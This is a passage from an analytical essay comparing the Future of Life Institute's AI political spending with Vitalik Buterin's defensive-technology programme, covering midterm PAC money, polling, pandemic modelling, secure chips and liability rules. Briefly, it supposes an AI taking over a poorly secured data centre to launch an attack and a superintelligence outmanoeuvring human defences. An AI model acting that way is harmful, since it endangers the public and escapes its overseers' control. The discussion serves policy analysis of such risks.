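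The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside the company, and Brockman's own message supports the claim about internal pressure. The next month, some OpenAI employees pledged a combined total of over $200,000 to Guardrails. The pledges came after his message, so they can't have changed his mind, but they do show that some employees were still angry enough to fund the other side.

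Ron Conway, a prominent Democratic donor, regretted giving to Leading the Future, according to his aide Jay Carney. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) found that the super PAC's October filing listed no new donations for the third quarter. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

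Leading the Future's record supports Buterin's warning. The large fund, meant to make politicians afraid of regulating AI, cost its founders money, embarrassed a company that had not contributed, and gave opponents a name to campaign against. Public First, the other large fund, did fairly well over the same months. It lost its most expensive race but kept raising and spending money. The difference is probably due to what the two funds wanted. Leading the Future sought fewer rules when AI systems were breaking into real companies' networks and most voters wanted more regulation. Hashim and Irwin blame its decline above all on that misjudgment.

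FLI asks for things that most people say they want, so it should be less likely to provoke this kind of revolt than Leading the Future. But a single fortune from a joke cryptocurrency pays for nearly all of its work, and an opponent could use that against it.

### Whether AI has become a partisan issue

Before most of the election money arrived, ordinary Democrats and Republicans had similar views on AI. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. In that survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults that June, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life.

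These polls are a baseline for measuring polarisation. Detecting a partisan backlash requires asking similar samples the same questions after the campaigns and checking whether the parties have moved apart. FLI's February 2026 survey can't show this, because it used different wording and came just as FLI's own advertising began. In September 2026, a month and a half before the election, *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified to Go Against the AI* (Wilkins, 2026) still described large majorities in both parties as wanting action against the industry, which suggests that voters had not split dramatically by then.

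Politicians are further apart. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from one (sceptical of AI) to five (strongly supportive). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, though Rouhandeh found that views on AI overall were largely mixed across party lines. He attributes the Republicans' position to the Trump administration, whose economic programme depends on AI. If he is right, the administration has done more to divide the parties than any super PAC has.

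Campaign spending has started to split the same way. By late October, pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Sceptical groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. Some campaigners welcome this split. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the Guardrails Alliance, told Curi that Republican leaders were on the wrong side of public opinion and that Democrats should step in "boldly". Trump's allies have attacked Anthropic and safety advocates connected with effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar.

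Any lasting split would hurt people who want AI laws. Leading the Future told Curi that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and therefore a broad coalition. The group has an obvious interest in slowing its opponents down, but it is right about the votes, and a bill also has to get past a Republican president. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the Democratic victory is enough to upset Republican plans to override state AI laws. Passing a strong federal law is much harder, and the issue's bipartisan appeal was one of the safety side's greatest advantages.

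Some campaigners have seen the danger. In July, Public First's nonprofit arm announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). FLI has been more careful about this than most, with a coalition that includes both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Some Republicans also break the pattern. Nathaniel Moran, for example, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting him, even though it raised its money to prevent regulation.

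Large campaigns don't have to be partisan. Super PACs are pushed toward partisanship because they work by helping one candidate beat another, while an issue campaign like FLI's can address both parties' voters at once. Buterin criticizes all "big money pools" alike, but how partisan a campaign is seems to depend more on its type than its size.

### What happens when people learn who is paying

Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky (2013) tested this directly in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* They showed people an attack advertisement from an outside group and gave some of them information about its donors. Those who learned about the donors thought better of the attacked candidate than those who saw only the advertisement, apparently because they discounted the message when they could see whose interests it served. The effect depended on the amount and form of the information.

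This seems to conflict with the finding by Coppock and his colleagues that the sender of an advertisement hardly matters. The most likely explanation is that viewers can't tell who is behind a super PAC from a name like "American Mission." They can't hold the funding against the message unless they learn that it comes from investors in AI companies, and most never do.

Disclosure would probably hurt an industry group more than FLI, because an AI investor who pays for advertisements against AI rules has a financial interest in defeating them, while FLI has no comparable interest in a ban on superintelligence. Disclosure would be more awkward for Public First, the safety side's other large funder, which has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic would have to obey any new rules but might find them easier to comply with than a smaller rival would. A voter who learned this could reasonably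 wonder whether a request for regulation was an attempt to hold competitors back. The same suspicion might weaken FLI's warnings, even though FLI takes no money from AI companies and has campaigned against Anthropic.

### Whether FLI would do better to stay out

Buterin says FLI's answer to him is that the AI companies are lobbying and somebody has to oppose them. The midterms support the general point. Leading the Future planned to frighten candidates away from regulation, but the plan became much less effective when other donors showed that they would defend the people the group attacked. If everyone on the safety side had followed Buterin's advice, candidates would have faced $36 million of industry money with little to counter it. Public anger about data centres would still have helped them, but politicians in a primary have to worry about who will pay for advertising.

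Research on lobbying also gives FLI some support. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and interviewed people on every side. Policy usually stayed the same. The richer side had only a weak advantage, partly because wealthy and poor groups were often on the same side, while defenders of the status quo had a much bigger advantage. On AI, the status quo is that companies may build what they like, so people who want a law have to push hard just to get it considered, and nothing changes if they stop lobbying.

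It is less clear that FLI itself has to campaign. Other groups put about $44 million into the elections without it. FLI's advertisements started nine months before election day, and Kalla and Broockman found that the effects of early persuasion usually fade before people vote. Iowa, Maine and Michigan, three of the five states where FLI launched the advertisements, elected Democratic senators over Republicans whom a conservative AI group had supported. But Democrats also won that year in Kansas, where FLI had not launched its campaign, so FLI can take little credit for these results.

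The argument about lobbyists would be most convincing if FLI spent its money on lobbying, where legislators and their staff settle details that most voters never hear about. Its reported lobbying spending is small compared with its marketing spending, and charity law would allow it to lobby much more. Buterin's warning about backlash gives FLI little reason to leave politics, but the evidence on advertising is a reason to move some money from television to lobbying over how bills are drafted and negotiated.

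## The defensive technology Buterin would fund instead

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, after "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants nearly all technology to advance faster. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. "Differential" means that people choose which technologies to speed up. Buterin wants them to choose technologies that defend against disease, hacking and disinformation, and that work without a government or company controlling them.

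### Why he wants defence to be cheap

People need a powerful protector where attacking is easy and defending is hard, and that protector may never give the power back. Easier defence lets them manage with less central control. Buterin's main example is Switzerland, which leaves a great deal to its cantons and to referendums. He credits good political strategy for this, but also the mountains, which make the country hard to invade. His contrasting example is the open Eurasian steppe. Better technology could provide some of the protection that mountains do. Governments have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly, and less reason to violate everyone's privacy to catch hackers if computers are secure.

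The history is suggestive at best. Afghanistan is also mountainous but has rarely had a free government, so being easy to defend is probably only one of several things a free country needs.

Buterin also has a practical reason to prefer defence to punishment. He once advised Gitcoin Grants, which funds public projects partly according to how many people donate to them. After people argued over funding for Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and "lots of people hated it". He concluded that groups without a central authority find it especially hard to agree on whom to penalise. Defensive technology reduces how often they need to agree on this. For example, people can use an air filter without deciding who brought in the virus.

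Buterin's follow-up essay *d/acc* (2025) explains the programme by describing what goes wrong when someone leaves out part of it. Speeding up everything and spreading power widely without favouring defence creates a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking over by promising to prevent one. Building defences under central control may make the centre itself the danger. He cites Covid, which may have come from research that several governments funded, and which the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge was airborne. Trying to halt technology means losing its benefits and letting whoever cheats most get ahead, though he accepts that slowing down can work for a while, as it has with the spread of nuclear weapons.

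He extended the argument beyond safety in "Balance of Power", an essay of 30 December 2025. CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration* lists the three forces he worries about as Big Government, Big Business and Big Mob. All three drive progress but become dangerous when they grow too strong. He thinks economies of scale now outpace the forces that used to keep them in check, according to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, and he wants governments to make the owners of powerful technology share it. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies* describes another of his remedies. Adversarial interoperability means building products that work with a dominant company's product without its permission. For example, an app that showed messages from several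 social networks in one place would make it easier to leave any of them.

### Catching epidemics early and slowing them down

Buterin illustrates the biological part of d/acc with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Monitoring of wastewater and social media has stopped two earlier outbreaks. When a new virus appears, a software update lets people's pocket air testers recognise it. Most people do nothing special and rely on the filters and ventilation that buildings already have. About 60% follow simple advice to put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home after a positive test. The outbreak is over in two months.

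This works if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would normally infect three others, and that filters stop half of those infections. Suppose also that 60% of people follow the advice and pass on 80% fewer infections, which leaves 1 − 0.6 × 0.8, or 52%, of the infections that would occur without the advice. With both measures, each person infects an average of 3 × 0.5 × 0.52, or 0.78, others.

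| Measures | People each case infects | New cases in the tenth round, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | About 5.9 million |
| Filters only | 1.5 | About 5,800 |
| Advice only | 1.56 | About 8,500 |
| Both | 0.78 | About 8 |

The two measures together stop the outbreak even when two people in five ignore the advice, though neither is enough alone. Buterin therefore hopes to avoid mandates, which he blames for a lasting political backlash after Covid. A disease in which each person normally infects four or more others would require stronger measures.

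Early detection means these measures have fewer cases to deal with. If cases double every week, noticing an outbreak three weeks sooner means facing an eighth as many.

### Hardware and software that people can check

Much of Buterin's work on computer security concerns what a hacker can reach after getting in. In 2023 he praised the separate security chips in phones, which can protect a person's keys even if someone has hacked the rest of the phone. He also praised web browsers that keep programs away from a computer's files, and GrapheneOS, a phone operating system that is harder to break into. These protections matter more as AI gets better at hacking.

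Owners still have to trust whoever made the chip. On 26 November 2026 Buterin published an analysis of how engineers could design chips in the open. Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Details Open-Source Chip Design Stack* (2026) reported his view that security requires checking a device down to its transistors. Engineers first use a language such as Verilog to describe what a chip should do. Software turns that description into a netlist, which lists the chip's logic gates and their connections. Other software arranges the gates on the silicon, and a factory makes the chip. Somebody could add a hidden weakness at any of these stages, so buyers need both the published description and a way to check that the finished chip matches it. That check is difficult because a chip may contain billions of transistors.

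He also relies heavily on *zero-knowledge proofs*, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A website could check that a visitor is a real citizen of some country, and has only one account, without learning the visitor's name. Websites now often fight spam by requiring a login or blocking people who hide their location. These proofs would keep out fake accounts without giving the website personal information about every user.

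### Tools for working out what is true

Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence by how easily people agree on who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that a thief who breaks into a wallet is in the wrong, but people disagree about which posts are misinformation. An official fact-checker would need authority to settle those disagreements, so Buterin prefers tools that identify agreement between opposing groups.

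His favourite example is Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to other people's posts. A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide which notes appear. Instead, the software tries to explain each rating by four things:

Expected rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The method estimates raters' viewpoints and notes' slants from past ratings, so nobody has to label anyone as left or right. If one camp likes a note and the other dislikes it, the method attributes the difference to slant, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If both camps like it, slant can't explain the ratings, so the score rises and the note appears. The obvious weakness is that a note repeating a mistake both camps share will also score well.

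A contract in a prediction market might pay $1 if an outbreak reaches 10,000 cases. A price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Traders with better estimates can profit by correcting the price. Buterin admits that most of these markets attract too little money to be reliable, and suggests that AIs could trade in them.

These tools are also the part of d/acc furthest from political advertising. Buterin borrows Scott Alexander's term "symmetric weapon" for something equally useful to either side, such as rhetoric. FLI's advertisements about work and family are rhetoric, even if their cause is good.

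### What he has paid for

Balvi, the research initiative that Buterin funded from the Indian half of the SHIB gift, has spent its money on airborne disease. Buterin lists air filtering and monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, research on germ-killing ultraviolet light, and cheap tests. Balvi also funded the vaccine projects RaDVaC and PopVax, research on long Covid, and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for signs of an epidemic. Balvi has insisted that the projects be open source. Buterin does not say how much money any of them received.

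The results are hard to judge. In January 2025 Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines and wider recognition that healthy indoor air matters. Both are encouraging, but he didn't estimate how many infections the work had prevented. In 2023 he had written that "a medium amount of funding" could create a system able to detect a new disease and deliver vaccines worldwide within a month. That looks optimistic, because large vaccine trials are expensive and usually take much longer.

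In March 2026, the press reported that he had committed roughly $40 million more, largely for secure hardware. The amount is slightly less than FLI spent in 2025 alone. There seems to be no public breakdown by project, and it is too early to expect finished products. A leading phone processor can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so the money is more likely to fund small security chips made with older methods than a rival to Apple's processors.

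Others have taken up the idea. When the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours published its interview with Buterin, it also promoted a programme for defensive-technology start-ups run by the investor Entrepreneur First. Start-ups could raise more private money than Buterin can give, but they need something to sell, so this route suits secure phones better than free vaccine designs.

### Whether defence can keep up

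Strong defence in one field does little against an attack in another. Suppose Buterin's four fields (physical, biological, cyber and information defence) each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, which makes the overall chance about 3.9%. Cutting the biological risk by nine-tenths lowers the overall chance only to about 3.1%, and the reduction is smaller if attackers switch to an easier target. Buterin proposes working on every field at once, and he points out that they help one another. For instance, people will share health data more readily if cryptography protects their privacy. But working on every field makes the programme much larger and more expensive than a list of promising technologies suggests.

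Some defensive tools also help attackers. A phone that the police can't break into protects criminals as well as dissidents, and software that finds security weaknesses can be used to fix or exploit them. Buterin concedes that nobody can sort technologies perfectly into offensive and defensive, but he thinks the distinction is still useful, much as people can value freedom while arguing about its limits.

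Buterin called the objection about time the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay. Critics told him that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence three years after that, there isn't enough time to build all these defences, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous technology down.

Events in 2026 gave the critics some support. According to Yudkowsky, So8res (Nate Soares) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Anthropic found by March that its Mythos model could hack about as well as a national government. In April the company launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. An open-weight model had similar abilities by September. Glasswing was defensive, as d/acc requires, but far from decentralised. Defenders got a few months' head start because one company kept its model closed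 and chose who could use it.

Defences can also stop working suddenly. On 3 December, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that US security agencies and eight large companies were urging a rapid move to *post-quantum cryptography*, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The appeal followed recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Replacement methods already exist, which is good news for d/acc, but they protect people only after they upgrade their devices, and an attacker needs to find just one device that hasn't been updated.

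Buterin has never claimed that d/acc solves the harder problem of superintelligence. Better air and safer phones would limit some of the weapons a hostile AI could use, but he expects a mind far more capable than ours to find others. He also doubts that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, though many people who share his dislike of central control hope they would. His doubt comes partly from Ethereum, whose developers worked for years to stop any one program from running most of the network. The leading program's share fell from over 70% to under 45% only because people deliberately worked to reduce it. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead too fast for anyone to react. Even if the AIs did balance one another, he fears that humans would live as their pets.

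In 2023 Buterin suggested that people build AI as a tool that works closely with its user, then connect it to the brain, and eventually merge with it. This approach would keep humans involved in decisions, but it is probably the slowest part of his programme. Brain implants need surgery and years of medical trials, while an AI company can release a new model every few months.

Defensive technology also has to reach people, which often takes law and public money. Balvi modelled its work on that of the nineteenth-century engineers who helped defeat cholera by cleaning the water supply. Cities used taxes and legal powers to build much of that system. Clean air presents a similar problem. A café owner who installs filters pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to customers and the people they would have infected. Too few owners will buy filters unless building rules require them or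 governments help pay.

Buterin's own examples also involve governments. He credits an international treaty with the recovery of the ozone layer, and government funding with part of the fall in the price of solar panels. His plan for compulsory sharing of technology would need a government to enforce it. He could still distinguish this from the politics he criticised in March, since a campaign for clean air doesn't require anyone to trust a particular company and gives other countries no reason to feel threatened. In 2024, FLI asked Congress to fund similar defences, so it and Buterin could lobby for those together.

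### The rules he would accept

Buterin's d/acc puts defensive technology ahead of regulatory control, as MEXC says, but he does not reject regulation. He defended California's SB-1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for models costing over $100 million to train, against the charge that it threatened open source. The threshold was too high to affect most open models. He did complain that the bill was too closely fitted to current technology. DeepSeek soon trained a model close to the best ones for a reported $6 million, far below the bill's threshold.

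Buterin prefers *liability*, which lets people sue for the harm an AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what to do with an AI, and he expects this to encourage tools that do what their users intend. Since many users couldn't pay for a disaster, he would also accept liability for companies that offer the AI as a service and for its developers. FLI also wants developers to be liable.

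His more unusual idea is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable. If an AI took over a badly protected data centre and used it in an attack, its owner would owe some of the damages. Companies and their insurers would then have a reason to buy better security everywhere. But the rule would sometimes punish victims, and liability works poorly against the largest risks, because no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

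If liability isn't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort could achieve as much as a century of complacent work. Over two years, a 90% cut would leave AI developers with about ten weeks' worth of their normal computing, and a 99% cut would leave them with about one week's worth. Researchers could still find more efficient methods, so progress would slow by somewhat less than that.

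He has also considered something close to FLI's main demand. In 2023 he ran nine polls on social media, asking whether people would rather have one group monopolise advanced AI with a ten-year lead or have everyone wait ten years. Most voters chose to wait in every poll, and in seven of them the margin was at least two to one. His followers don't represent the public, but after seeing the results he asked whether a ban on the most advanced AI research might be more popular than licensing, if governments also required developers to publish the models they were still allowed to build. When FLI called for a prohibition on superintelligence two years later, it didn't include that requirement.

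### Where his programme meets FLI's

Every item in Aguirre's reply of March 2026 has a counterpart in Buterin's essays.

| Aguirre's item | Buterin's counterpart | Where they may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | Tools that help opposing groups find agreement | FLI also builds coalitions to win laws |
| Epistemics | Community Notes and prediction markets | Very little |
| Compute governance | A temporary worldwide cut in computing | Who controls it, and whether they can make exceptions |
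| Secure chips | Chips whose owners can check them | Whether the chip protects its owner or restricts what the owner does |
| Formal verification | Proofs that cryptographic software works as intended | Very little |

Epistemics and formal verification are the easiest areas for cooperation. Aguirre's forecasting site, Metaculus, does much the same job as a prediction market. A proof that a program never releases a secret key is useful whether the program protects a wallet or the weights of a dangerous AI. But formal verification covers only what engineers can state precisely, and nobody knows how to state "safe for humanity" in a form a computer could check.

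Buterin and FLI have also made similar proposals on chips. In January 2025 Buterin suggested building industrial AI hardware that would stop working without weekly signatures from three major international bodies. Two months later, FLI proposed chips with renewable licences. Both proposals involve a remote switch, so anyone who objects to that in principle would have to object to both.

The main difference is that Buterin's signatures would work on every device or none, so the three bodies could not shut down one company and spare its rival. At least one of the bodies would have to be independent of any military, and consumer computers would have no lock. A licence can be selective, which lets officials stop a dangerous user without disrupting hospitals and banks, but also lets them favour a company they trust. Buterin gives up that precision to prevent favouritism. However, each of the three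 bodies could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

Governments would probably want unlocked chips for their armed forces, the kind of exemption Buterin expects in other AI rules. A worldwide pause would then stop companies but not armed forces.
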